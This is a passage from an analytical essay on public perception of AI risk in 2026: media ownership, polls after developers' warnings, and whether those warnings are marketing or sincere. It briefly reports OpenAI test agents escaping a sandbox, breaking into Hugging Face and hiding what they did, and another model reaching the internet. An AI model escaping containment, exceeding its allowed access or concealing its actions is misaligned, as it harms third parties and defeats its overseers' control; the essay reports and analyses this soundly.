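The researchers conclude that the media and the public had different agendas, and that the media had limited power to amplify particular risks. The topics support the claim of different agendas better than the risk scores do, because three of the top four risks for articles are also the top three for comments, in the same order. The comments' scores for the labour market and leakage fall below the researchers' own threshold, and only 0.025 separates first place from fifth.

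The scores also measure how closely a comment resembles a topic, not how worried the commenter is. A comment that called fears about jobs ridiculous would score about as high on the labour market as one from somebody afraid of being sacked. The commenters were also replying to articles, so they had already accepted the newspapers' choice of subject to some extent. Kim and Jung acknowledge this last problem and say they had no fully objective measure of amplification.

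The study's list of risks includes problems with human control over AI, listed under governance, but not human extinction. The study therefore cannot show how Korean newspapers covered developers' catastrophic warnings, even though the study period included the open letter and the extinction statement of 2023.

The Korean results are still evidence against the idea that newspapers simply determine what people worry about. Readers who saw many articles about business opportunities went on to write about their own losses. If an owner did make his newspaper calmer about AI, its readers might not become calmer.

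### How to find out whether ownership matters

No study has shown that ownership has changed any outlet's coverage of AI risk. The telecommunications research suggests that ownership could affect coverage when an owner has a lot to lose, and the recall study suggests that advertising could affect it too. Neither can show that CBS, *The Washington Post* or *Time* has softened or sharpened a story about AI.

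Researchers could use the purchase of CNN to test whether a change of owner affects a network's coverage of AI. They could list events that began outside any newsroom, such as lawsuits, METR reports and security incidents, from the two years before October 2026 and the two years after. They would then record whether CNN covered each event within a week, and whether networks that kept the same owner did. They would also separate events involving OpenAI, a major customer of Oracle, from those involving OpenAI's rivals.

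Suppose CNN covered 60% of the OpenAI events before the takeover and 40% after it, while its coverage of events at rival developers fell from 50% to 45%. Its coverage of OpenAI would have fallen by 15 percentage points more than its coverage of rivals. If the difference between the two declines was 3 points at the other networks, the estimated effect of the takeover would be a drop of 12 points.

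The study would need many events to detect even a twelve-point difference. The calculation combines eight percentages, each with its own random error. If each percentage were based on 100 events, and every decision to cover an event were independent, the margin of error would be about 28 points. Comparing how different networks handled the same event would reduce that margin somewhat. Including many outlets, as Beattie and colleagues did, would help more.

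The comparison with OpenAI's rivals controls for changes unrelated to Oracle, such as an editor's lack of interest in AI, but it would miss bias in favor of the AI industry as a whole, because an owner who wanted all AI dangers played down would reduce both kinds of coverage equally. To detect that bias, researchers need a second comparison with hazards in which the Ellisons have no stake, such as faulty medicines. Coders who don't know which outlet published a story should also record whether it describes the possible harm, quotes an independent source and mentions the owner's interest.

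Licensing deals would provide a larger sample, since many publishers have signed them and the dates are public. However, publishers that choose to sign may already have been friendlier to AI. Researchers could check this by examining whether coverage was changing before the deal. If a publisher's stories about OpenAI softened only after it signed with the company, and its stories about Anthropic did not soften, general friendliness towards AI would be a poor explanation.

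## The warnings of September 2026 and the polls that followed

Finding out whether a change of owner affects news coverage would take years, but pollsters can measure public worry within days. In September 2026, the public had recently learned that an OpenAI test had ended with AI agents breaking into another company. A researcher then left Anthropic in protest, and the heads of three competing developers called for a slowdown. Pollsters published five national surveys of Americans between 16 September and 8 October, so it is possible to follow the warnings in order and then look for a change in opinion.

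### The break-in at Hugging Face

Consistent with the framework, the episode began with an event. OpenAI was testing models in a sandbox, a closed computer environment meant to keep them off the open internet, but the models got out. About 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, then hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to try to complete the test. ABC News dates OpenAI's disclosure to August. According to the Reuters report *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026), neither company noticed the attack at first.

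OpenAI was both the source of the hazard and the first to describe it. METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, then published reports that revealed the size of the swarm and the agents' attempt to conceal what they had done. Those details gave the event most of its signal value. A break-in at a software company would not ordinarily frighten the public, but hundreds of programs that coordinate an attack and hide it suggest that nobody is in control. Krystal Jackson, the security specialist, warned ABC News' readers that vague instructions might next time lead a swarm to attack hospitals.

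ABC News noted that testers had deliberately removed safeguards before this attack and before similar ones by Anthropic's and Meta's models. A week later, Lange, who had only a sentence for the subject, wrote that OpenAI's agents had "escaped a controlled test" and did not mention that the safeguards had been removed. The shorter version is more alarming, much like the Associated Press's 1979 advisory about the hydrogen bubble. The missing fact is only partly reassuring, though, because the sandbox should have contained the models with or without their usual safeguards.

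The incident spread slowly at first. Most people in Engagious' August focus groups had not heard of it.

### A resignation, an essay and two posts

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, quotes his accusation that the company was "gambling with our lives" and his claim that the people building the technology "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". Coxon added a moral judgement, a memorable image and testimony about his colleagues' private beliefs, but no new fact about what the models can do. The testimony, from someone who had given up his job, was probably the most persuasive part, because it addresses the suspicion that developers say one thing in public and think another.

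Evan Hubinger, a scientist who still worked at Anthropic, echoed the warning. He put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within the next decade at more than 10%, Lange reported. A numerical estimate is easy to repeat, and unlike most warnings about extinction, his covered a specific period.

By 12 September Amodei had published an essay, "We must pace the frontier", which warned of "serious" risks and called on the leading American AI companies to cooperate in slowing down. Coxon had accused one company, Anthropic, of recklessness, but Amodei described a problem that all the leading companies would have to solve together. Anyone who heard only his version might not learn that a departing employee had criticised Anthropic's conduct.

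Altman and Musk had both endorsed the call by 15 September. Altman acknowledged on X that AI could go "very badly". He gave little detail, but his support turned one company's position into something close to an industry position. Musk referred readers on X to a 2014 post in which he had said AI could prove more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Kasperson and colleagues thought the association with those weapons had done much to make nuclear power frightening. As with the extinction statement of 2023, the three executives' warnings were not independent evidence, and this time the executives were also responding to one another.

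### The president, the Security Council and a pause

Politicians then took sides on the warnings. President Trump dismissed talk of existential risk, according to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), and opposed a slowdown because he thought it would give China an advantage. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, disagreed, saying in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), "We need to pump the brakes until we have rules in place." The dispute did not follow party lines neatly, because Steve Bannon, a close ally of Trump, also wanted federal action. With midterm elections due on 3 November, a person's view of the developers' warning could now also express a view of the president.

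Altman also appeared before the UN Security Council that month. The council deals mainly with wars and threats to peace, so the setting alone associated AI with such dangers.

From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. Altman had endorsed a general slowdown only days earlier, but given what prompted it, the pause is better evidence of trouble with containment than of a wish to slow the industry. For anyone who remembered the Hugging Face incident, a second model reaching the internet was a stronger signal of risk than the first, because it suggested a pattern.

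The timing of the polls limits how much each step could have affected them. Politico and CBS News finished polling before the pause began, and Reuters/Ipsos finished on the day it started. Only the Quinnipiac and AP-NORC results, published on 30 September and 8 October, could reflect the pause to any real extent.

### What the pollsters asked

Politico's poll came first. Public First, a London firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. It asked how great a risk there was that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Anadolu Agency reports that 17% called this "almost certain", 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate. According to Landymore, 22% thought the risk was very small or absent. Anadolu Agency and Landymore both write that "about two-thirds" saw at least a moderate risk, while Common Dreams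 gives 63%, which is the better figure because it matches the sum of the three published answers.

The same poll asked about the motives of AI leaders who warn about human extinction. About half of the respondents said these leaders believe what they say, 26% said the warnings were marketing meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important, and roughly a quarter chose neither.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried AI models would act on their own to harm people. They wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and they were optimistic about AI's contribution to science.

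Reuters and Ipsos polled 1,277 adults online over the four days ending 20 September, with a margin of error of 3 points. Lange reports that 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. In the poll, 69% had followed reports that leading developers wanted a slowdown and more oversight, and 55% said a slowdown would be a good thing, while 13% said it would be a bad thing.

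On 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% "very" and 35% "somewhat"). It also found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents.

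The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, jointly conducted the last of the five polls. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) presented the results on 8 October. According to the Associated Press's own report, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control.

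### How much the wording matters

These surveys and some earlier ones give very different impressions of how many Americans expect AI to end humanity.

| Survey | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Politico, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, May 2023 | AI could threaten civilization | 61% |
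| YouGov, June 2025 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 43% |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Politico, September 2026 | AI is "almost certain" to destroy humanity | 17% |

The lowest and highest figures both come from September 2026, so changes over time explain little of the spread. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction can reasonably be very concerned about it and still call it unlikely. That person would be among Quinnipiac's 73% but not among the 27% in the survey by The Argument, a magazine. Quinnipiac also asked whether AI "could potentially" threaten survival, which hardly anyone can rule out.

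Voters can also rate the risk from AI as high without treating it as a priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) found that only 6% of the 3,008 registered voters in the magazine's survey named AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all the voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI. The survey ended in early June, so it cannot show whether more voters prioritized AI in September.

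The answers a poll offers also affect how drastic public opinion appears. Politico offered a choice between pausing AI development, on the grounds that the technology is already "good enough", and continuing it for the benefits, and 48% wanted a pause while 31% wanted to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. Some people who chose a pause in Politico's poll would probably have chosen to slow down if they could.

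Headline writers also amplified the polls' findings. Politico's respondents had rated a risk, and some of those who rated it moderate may not have been afraid at all. Yet Common Dreams wrote in its headline that 63% "fear" the end of humanity, and Landymore's headline described the majority as "terrified". In the headline on Lange's report, "serious harm to society" became "disaster". A reader who saw only the headlines would think other people were more frightened than they had said, and might take that as a further sign of danger.

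### What changed in September

High figures in late September are not enough to show that the warnings raised them. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported results close to Politico's in May 2023, the day after Altman first testified to the Senate and two weeks before the extinction statement. To detect a change, a pollster has to ask similar people the same question before and after the warnings, so the next table includes only questions that a pollster repeated.

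| Pollster and question | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov: AI's effects on society will be negative | 34% (December 2024) | 47% (June 2025) | +13 |
| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) | +8 |
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) | +11 |
| Annenberg: AI's impact on the US will be negative | 42% (February–March 2026) | 39% (June–July 2026) | −3 |
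| Reuters/Ipsos: AI is having a negative impact on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) | +3 |
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) | −2 |

Only the last two rows compare polls from before and after the September warnings, and the changes in them are small and in opposite directions. The Reuters/Ipsos figure was the highest since the pollster began asking the question in March. But if the August poll also had a 3-point margin of error, the margin for the difference between the two polls is about 4.2 points (the square root of 3² + 3²). Two such polls would differ by 3 points or more about one time in six even if nobody had changed their mind.

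Annenberg's surveys show how much such figures move anyway. In late winter, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania found that 42% of respondents expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next decade. By the summer, the figure was 39% (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026). Between the two surveys, Anthropic had announced that Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release, and had published "When AI Builds Itself". If those warnings made people more pessimistic about AI, the effect was too small to show in the surveys.

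Quinnipiac University Poll's March survey, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), questioned 1,397 adults and had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the September margin was similar, the true change in pessimism about AI's effect on daily life lies between a fall of about 7 points and a rise of about 3, so a large jump looks unlikely.

The bigger increases came earlier. YouGov (2025) recorded a rise of 13 points in half a year. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found a rise of 8 points, which was sharpest among adults under 30, and Semafor had reported its figures by the end of July. In Gallup's longer series, 40% said in 2023 that AI did more harm than good, so the 2026 figure was a return to an old level after two years of improvement. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27% over the past year, and the expectation that AI will reduce the number of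 jobs rose from 73% to 79%. Worries about work may well have contributed more to the shift in opinion than developers' statements about extinction.

These results don't rule out an effect on fear of extinction in particular, because Reuters/Ipsos and Quinnipiac repeated general questions about AI's effects. A woman who in March expected AI to do more harm than good, because she thought it would take her job, could have become terrified of extinction in September and still given Quinnipiac the same answer. YouGov has asked about extinction directly since April 2023. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were "that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% chose one of the two most worried answers. That share had fallen to 37% by March 2025 and rose to 43% that June, and both of these changes were larger than either of the changes in September.

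YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on interviews from 18 to 21 September, describes a faster change than the Reuters/Ipsos or Quinnipiac figures suggest. It found that 53% of Democrats considered the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans.

### Two parties moving apart

That gap between the parties may partly explain the puzzle, because a steady national average can hide groups moving in opposite directions. The share of Americans who think AI is advancing too fast was about the same in September 2026 as in February. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put it at 63% in February. YouGov (2026) found 71% in early May and 65% at the end of the month. YouGov found 63% in late July, and AP-NORC found 64% in September.

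The parties' figures changed much more. In the poll at the end of May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was moving too quickly. By late July the figures were 68% and 56%. In the AP-NORC poll they were about three quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans. On these numbers, the gap between the parties grew from 5 points to roughly 25 in four months, mainly because fewer Republicans were worried.

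This comparison is rough because AP-NORC and YouGov recruit people differently and word the question differently, and the samples for each party are small enough that a difference of several points could be chance. Republicans' concern had already fallen by July, before Trump dismissed the September warnings, so his reply cannot have started the decline.

YouGov's polling on extinction shows a similar split over a longer period. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. By 2026, the figure had risen to 61% among liberals but had barely changed among conservatives, at 44%. Both groups had heard broadly the same warnings from broadly the same developers, so something else must explain the difference, perhaps the politicians and news outlets each group trusts. In the framework's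 terms, the same signal seems to have led to amplification among liberals but not among conservatives.

The gap was smaller in the Politico poll, where 60% of Trump's 2024 voters and 70% of Kamala Harris's saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity.

### Why the polls cannot isolate the developers' words

Even if the 3-point rise in the Reuters/Ipsos poll was real, a reader might credit it to the wrong cause. Within about five weeks, Americans heard about the break-in at Hugging Face, the attacks by other companies' models, Coxon's resignation, Hubinger's estimate and the executives' statements. This was also during an election campaign in which AI data centres had become an issue in major races. These stories often appeared together. In Pakistan's *Express Tribune*, Anadolu Agency's report on the Politico poll ran beside a headline about OpenAI's agents probing Hugging Face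 for weaknesses two months before the main attack.

The events also influenced one another. Amodei's essay might have attracted far less attention without the resignation, and the break-in made the resignation easier to take seriously. If so, the essay's contribution to the rise can't be separated from that of the other events.

An experiment would deal with this by keeping some people from hearing the warnings, but no such control group existed in September. The 31% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll who did not say they had followed the companies' calls for a slowdown are a poor substitute, because people choose how much news to follow, and those who already worried about AI probably paid more attention. If the people who followed the calls were gloomier than the rest, they might have been gloomier before the warnings.

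The baseline is also a problem. Reuters/Ipsos conducted its earlier poll in August, the same month OpenAI disclosed the break-in, so some respondents may already have heard about it. A before-and-after comparison would then miss part of the incident's effect. Almost everyone had also been hearing warnings about AI for years, so the September polls can at best measure the effect of another round of warnings, which may be much smaller than the effect of the first.

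The possible effect on those who heard the message is easier to estimate. If the companies' statements caused the whole 3-point rise, and only the 69% who had followed them reacted, then about 4 in every 100 of those people changed their answer to "negative". That seems plausible given the modest effects Hoes and Gilardi found with five headlines. The incidents alone could also have produced a change that small.

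A pollster interviewing people every day could have done better, because four days passed between the resignation and the first reports of the essay. Answers from those days would include the effect of Coxon's words but not Amodei's, and the pollster could compare them with answers from before 8 September and after 12 September. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point change, the pollster would need about 4,100 interviews in each period, or more than 1,000 a day during those four days. That is nearly as many people each day as Reuters/Ipsos questioned in its whole September poll.

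### Worried about AI, distrustful of those who warn about it

Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, yet 73% are concerned about the danger those leaders have been describing. These results seem hard to reconcile, and at least 47% of Americans must hold both views (73 + 74 − 100).

Part of the answer is that people could learn about AI risk from the news about Hugging Face and from films, without an executive's warning. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, told the Associated Press that people relate to *The Terminator*, in which robots kill almost everyone. His own main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

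Distrust can also be a reason to worry. A passenger who thinks the pilot is reckless will be more afraid of the flight, and hearing the pilot say that flying is dangerous won't help. Reuters/Ipsos found that 73% of respondents thought companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, which is both a criticism of the companies and a fear about AI. Quinnipiac's respondents were also more worried about people using AI to do harm than about AI agents acting alone. Quinnipiac did not ask which people they had in mind, but some may have been thinking of the companies.

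"Trust" also covers several judgements. About half of Politico's respondents thought the leaders believed their own warnings, while only 24% of Quinnipiac's had some or a lot of trust in them. If both polls are roughly right, many Americans think AI executives are sincere about the danger but still don't trust them. That is reasonable, since someone can accept that Altman is frightened of AI and still doubt that he will put the public's safety ahead of his company. The warning may even increase the doubt, because someone who says his product could kill everyone but keeps building it gives people a reason to question his judgement.

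The polls do not show which of these explanations matters most, and the published totals do not show whether people who see the warnings as marketing are less afraid. In the Politico poll, 63% said there was at least a moderate risk, 37% did not say so, and 26% suspected marketing. The 26% could all belong to the 37%, in which case their suspicion may have made them less alarmed. Or they could all belong to the 63%, in which case they saw a risk despite distrusting the developers who warned of it. Politico could settle this by publishing the answers to one question broken down by the answers to the other, and Quinnipiac could do the same for trust and concern about survival. If the people with the least trust in AI leaders turned out to be the most worried, developers would have little hope of calming the public with more reassurances.

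## Whether the warnings are marketing, political strategy or sincere

Politico's September poll found Americans divided over whether AI leaders' warnings about extinction are sincere or marketing. Commentators are divided too, and some see the warnings as a political strategy. Each explanation depends on several smaller claims, some much better supported than others.

### Danger as a sales pitch

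Critics of the warnings often call them criti-hype. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word in an essay called "You're Doing It Wrong: Notes on Criticism and Technology Hype". He defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype", according to Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). As the essay's title suggests, Vinsel was addressing critics. Someone who warns that an app can control its users' minds, for example, accepts and spreads the company's boast that the app is extremely persuasive. Writers now apply the word to AI companies' own staff, who both boast about their technology and warn about it.

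Serazio argues that a technology that could wipe out civilisation must be extremely powerful. Investors need to believe in that power, because nothing less would justify the money they have put in, and customers will assume that such a machine can "surely handle some work emails". He thinks the sales pitch has become more frenzied as the industry's finances have become shakier. Marx, a Canadian technology critic, also argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026) that stories of rogue AI win press coverage and impress investors. Marx considers the companies' effect on the environment a greater threat.

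Danger is not the same as usefulness, though the first step of the marketing argument treats them as if they were. A virus can kill millions of people and be useless for office work. Developers also warn that they might lose control of the technology, which is a defect in a product. An office manager who reads that AI agents broke out of a test and attacked another company may decide not to give one access to the payroll.

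Investors seem to pay for powerful AI, but a company can show that its AI is powerful with test results and sales, without mentioning extinction. According to *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), LeCun, who thinks the fears are ridiculous, now runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Nvidia also prospered while its CEO, Jensen Huang, was dismissing the warnings. Warnings might still bring in some extra money, but the industry can evidently raise a great deal without them.

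The step about customers is the weakest part of the argument. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* argues that founders kept telling the public their product could replace people or worse, and now seem baffled that people believed them. In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, even a text about AI's electricity use made people less inclined to use chatbots. But developers also sell a lot to businesses, whose managers may buy a product that the public dislikes.

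### Rules that burden rivals

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's chief adviser on AI, was the best-known critic to accuse Anthropic of political strategy. In October 2025 he wrote that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, Pietsch, 2025). Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it. Sacks said Anthropic was "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging start-ups.

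On this account, fear leads to regulation, which established developers can afford more easily than new ones, so the company that spread the fear ends up with fewer competitors. Alexander calls this the most popular of the cynical explanations. It persisted after the September alarm. In *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*, Wilcox (2026) described Anthropic's stock market listing that November as the culmination of a long campaign to amplify fear and rig the industry's rules.

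Both Sacks and his opponents have money at stake. Venture capitalists such as Sacks profit when start-ups face fewer rules. Fortune (2025) noted that Reid Hoffman, who defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys", is a partner at a firm that has invested in the company.

In August 2026 David Sacks accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is true, but the rules can still keep new companies out of a thriving industry.

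The rules Anthropic has supported offer a better reply to the charge of regulatory capture. It was the only major AI company to publicly back SB 53, a California AI safety law, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. The law's heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so most start-ups are exempt from them. A company that wanted to crush small rivals would have pushed for a law without that exemption.

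Sacks has a stronger case on open models, which anyone can download and modify. In July 2026 he attacked labelling Chinese open models as products of stolen intellectual property. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports his argument that the label would scare American developers away from such models. Two American companies, Thinking Machines and Cursor, had already built on a Chinese one. He added that Anthropic "doesn’t want to have the competition". Anthropic sells access to closed models, so the label would hurt its rivals and do it little harm. But because that dispute was about theft, it shows only that Anthropic would profit from some policies and doesn't establish that the company talks about extinction to get them.

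*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks also asked why companies that want to slow down need the government's permission. The usual answer is that a company that slows down alone may lose its lead, and that an agreement between competitors might break antitrust law. These obstacles are real, but a company that would prefer not to stop could also use them as an excuse. According to Kahn, OpenAI had already reported a two-week pause in training in August, which didn't require a new law.

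### Attention drawn away from present harms

Other critics think the warnings protect AI companies from embarrassment more than from competition. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk was again pushing aside dangers that already exist. Her example was military AI, which she said people already use to kill. The Associated Press report, carried by ABC News as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), lists other subjects the companies may find less comfortable, including data centres' environmental effects, hacking incidents and mass surveillance.

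The argument assumes that public attention is limited, that talk of extinction uses it up, and that companies would rather discuss a distant danger than a present one. The first assumption is reasonable for newspapers and parliaments. Experiments on individuals count against the second, since Hoes and Gilardi found that extinction headlines did not generally make people less worried about immediate harms.

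The third assumption is plausible because nobody can sue over a catastrophe that has not happened, but talk of catastrophe has not kept OpenAI out of trouble over present harms. Idaho's lawsuit against the company over harm to young users also cited the possible collapse of civilisation. The September alarm drew much of its force from the break-in at Hugging Face, the kind of incident that the alarm was supposedly hiding.

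If officials spend their time on extinction and neglect military AI, the neglect is just as harmful when nobody intended it, so Shoker's complaint doesn't depend on anyone's intent. Showing intent would require more specific evidence. For example, researchers could check whether companies warn about extinction more often in the weeks after bad news about a product.

Ball (2026), in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls AI extinction a story imposed by the industry. But Hawking and Bostrom were warning about AI in 2014, when neither had a model to sell, so AI companies may have spread the story but did not invent it.

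### The case for sincerity

When he resigned from Anthropic, Coxon seems to have expected to be accused of marketing. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He said many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, agreed. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

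Amodei and Altman both discussed the dangers of AI before their companies existed, which suggests that their fear did not begin as marketing. Alexander points to a 62-page record of an October 2013 debate in which Amodei and others, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, discussed how to deal with the risk from superintelligence. Amodei did not work in technology at the time, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015, months before OpenAI's founding, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

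Some believers have also risked or given up money for their beliefs. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Alexander estimates that Coxon probably gave up millions.

Alexander concludes that the cynical explanations are "clearly false". His evidence makes it very unlikely that the leaders made up their fears. It does less to explain why a company publicises those fears in a particular month, because someone can believe something for ten years and mention it mainly when it is useful. The people who made the clearest sacrifices had also left, so their sacrifices are better evidence of their own sincerity than of the sincerity of the executives who stayed and became rich.

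One of Alexander's own examples suggests that people within a single company may have different motives. In 2017 Page Hedley, a policy adviser whom Amodei had hired at OpenAI, presented executives with a plan to avoid a "catastrophic" arms race by forming a coalition of AI labs. Hedley later told *The New Yorker* that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company would raise more money and win, though this is one participant's memory of the meeting.

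The most common objection appears in the title of Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*. In Jacobin, Richard Seymour writes that people at these companies answer that if conscientious people do not build the technology, worse people will. A person could sincerely reason this way, but the same reasoning permits almost any speed as long as a rival is close behind, and a cynic would build just as fast. Outsiders therefore can't learn much about a developer's beliefs from its decision to keep building.

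The Associated Press asked Anthropic and OpenAI about their motives. Anthropic said it had been calling for regulation for several years, which is relevant to the suspicion that it started warning of the danger just before selling shares. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, pointed to the company's recent pause in training and said safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". The pause is better evidence of sincerity than a statement, although it followed a containment failure. Neither company said whether it would gain from the warnings.

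### A sincere warning can also sell

These explanations are compatible. Serazio writes that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising", and that it helps to sell AI whether or not anyone intends it to. Seymour does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say, but still calls the warnings a sales pitch. In *KI-Horrorwarnungen sind die ideale Werbung für Techriesen*, written for the German broadcaster n-tv, Lohner (2026) thinks warning about one's own product probably pays regardless of which risk is real. Altman joked in June 2015 that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

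In an interview with CNBC on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei said AI research had sped up so much that it was like being able to drive at 200 miles an hour after driving at 60. Anthropic's approach was "let’s only drive at 90 miles an hour" and use the rest of the capacity to build the model properly, according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*. A worried listener could take this as a promise of restraint, while an investor could take it as news that the technology was very powerful and that Anthropic still planned to move 50% faster than before.

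A speaker's reasons for believing and voicing a warning can differ from a company's reasons for repeating it. According to the Associated Press, Coxon wanted a pause in development, while the companies treated his post as a chance to draw attention to their safety work.

Commercial interest can affect what the public hears even if every speaker is sincere. Suppose 20 employees want to say publicly that they are afraid of AI. The company encourages the five whose posts make it look both powerful and responsible, and asks the other 15 to stay quiet. All five are sincere, but the public hears from them and not the others because their posts serve the company's interests. In the social amplification framework, the company is a station that filters messages without altering them. No published evidence shows that Anthropic or OpenAI selects employees' warnings in this way. Seymour describes Hubinger's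 statement as officially approved, while other people thought it was a blunder.

### Four ways to tell the explanations apart

Since the explanations can overlap, the useful question is how much each contributes. They lead to different expectations about what companies do.

| What to look at | If the aim is marketing | If the aim is favourable rules | If the fear is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private remarks | Calmer than public ones | Calmer than public ones | At least as worried as public ones |
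| Timing of warnings | Before fundraising and share sales | Before votes on regulation | After incidents and new test results |
| Rules the company supports | Popular ones that cost little | Ones that cost rivals more | Some that cost the company itself |
| Investors | They reward alarm | Only better rules matter | The fear persists even if investors dislike it |

The evidence from private remarks favours sincerity. Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and Anthropic for about three years in all, reported more fear in private than in public. Hedley's presentation was also private. But these are the recollections of a few people, and staff who are worried about AI probably talk mostly to others who are too. Internal messages would be better evidence, and the states' lawsuits may force OpenAI to produce some.

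Coxon resigned about ten weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. Sacks suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). According to Axios, many people saw Hubinger's post as either a communications disaster or calculated "fear marketing".

If it was, the plan was risky. Sacks himself called for Anthropic's share offering to be paused until someone had investigated Coxon's claims, according to The Next Web. Hubinger also said that Anthropic still had no plan for controlling a superintelligence, which could discourage prospective investors.

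Coincidences in timing are also easy to find, because AI companies raise money so often. If a company raises money every six months and a critic suspects any warning issued in the two months beforehand, a third of warnings would look suspicious even if the company issued them on random dates. A fair test would compare the rate of warnings before fundraising with the rate at other times.

Altman's record does not fit the marketing account very well. OpenAI was seeking enormous sums for data centres when he appeared before the Senate in May 2025, yet his written statement did not mention extinction. If alarm were the best way to attract capital, he would have had good reason to keep raising the subject. He returned to it in September 2026, when OpenAI was also considering a share sale, which fits the marketing account better.

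Anthropic's support for SB 53, a law that binds the company itself, is slight evidence that its warnings are sincere. The law mainly requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and Anthropic was already publishing such plans. OpenAI said only after the law had passed that it could "live with it", according to The Decoder.

The restrictions of June 2026 hurt the companies more. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of its model GPT-5.6, and that a directive forced Anthropic to suspend its newest models. The companies that had warned most loudly were among the first to face restrictions. This counts against the view that the warnings are a way to burden competitors, but it doesn't refute it, since a strategy can backfire and neither company had asked for these particular measures.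 Sacks opposed restricting access to the models.

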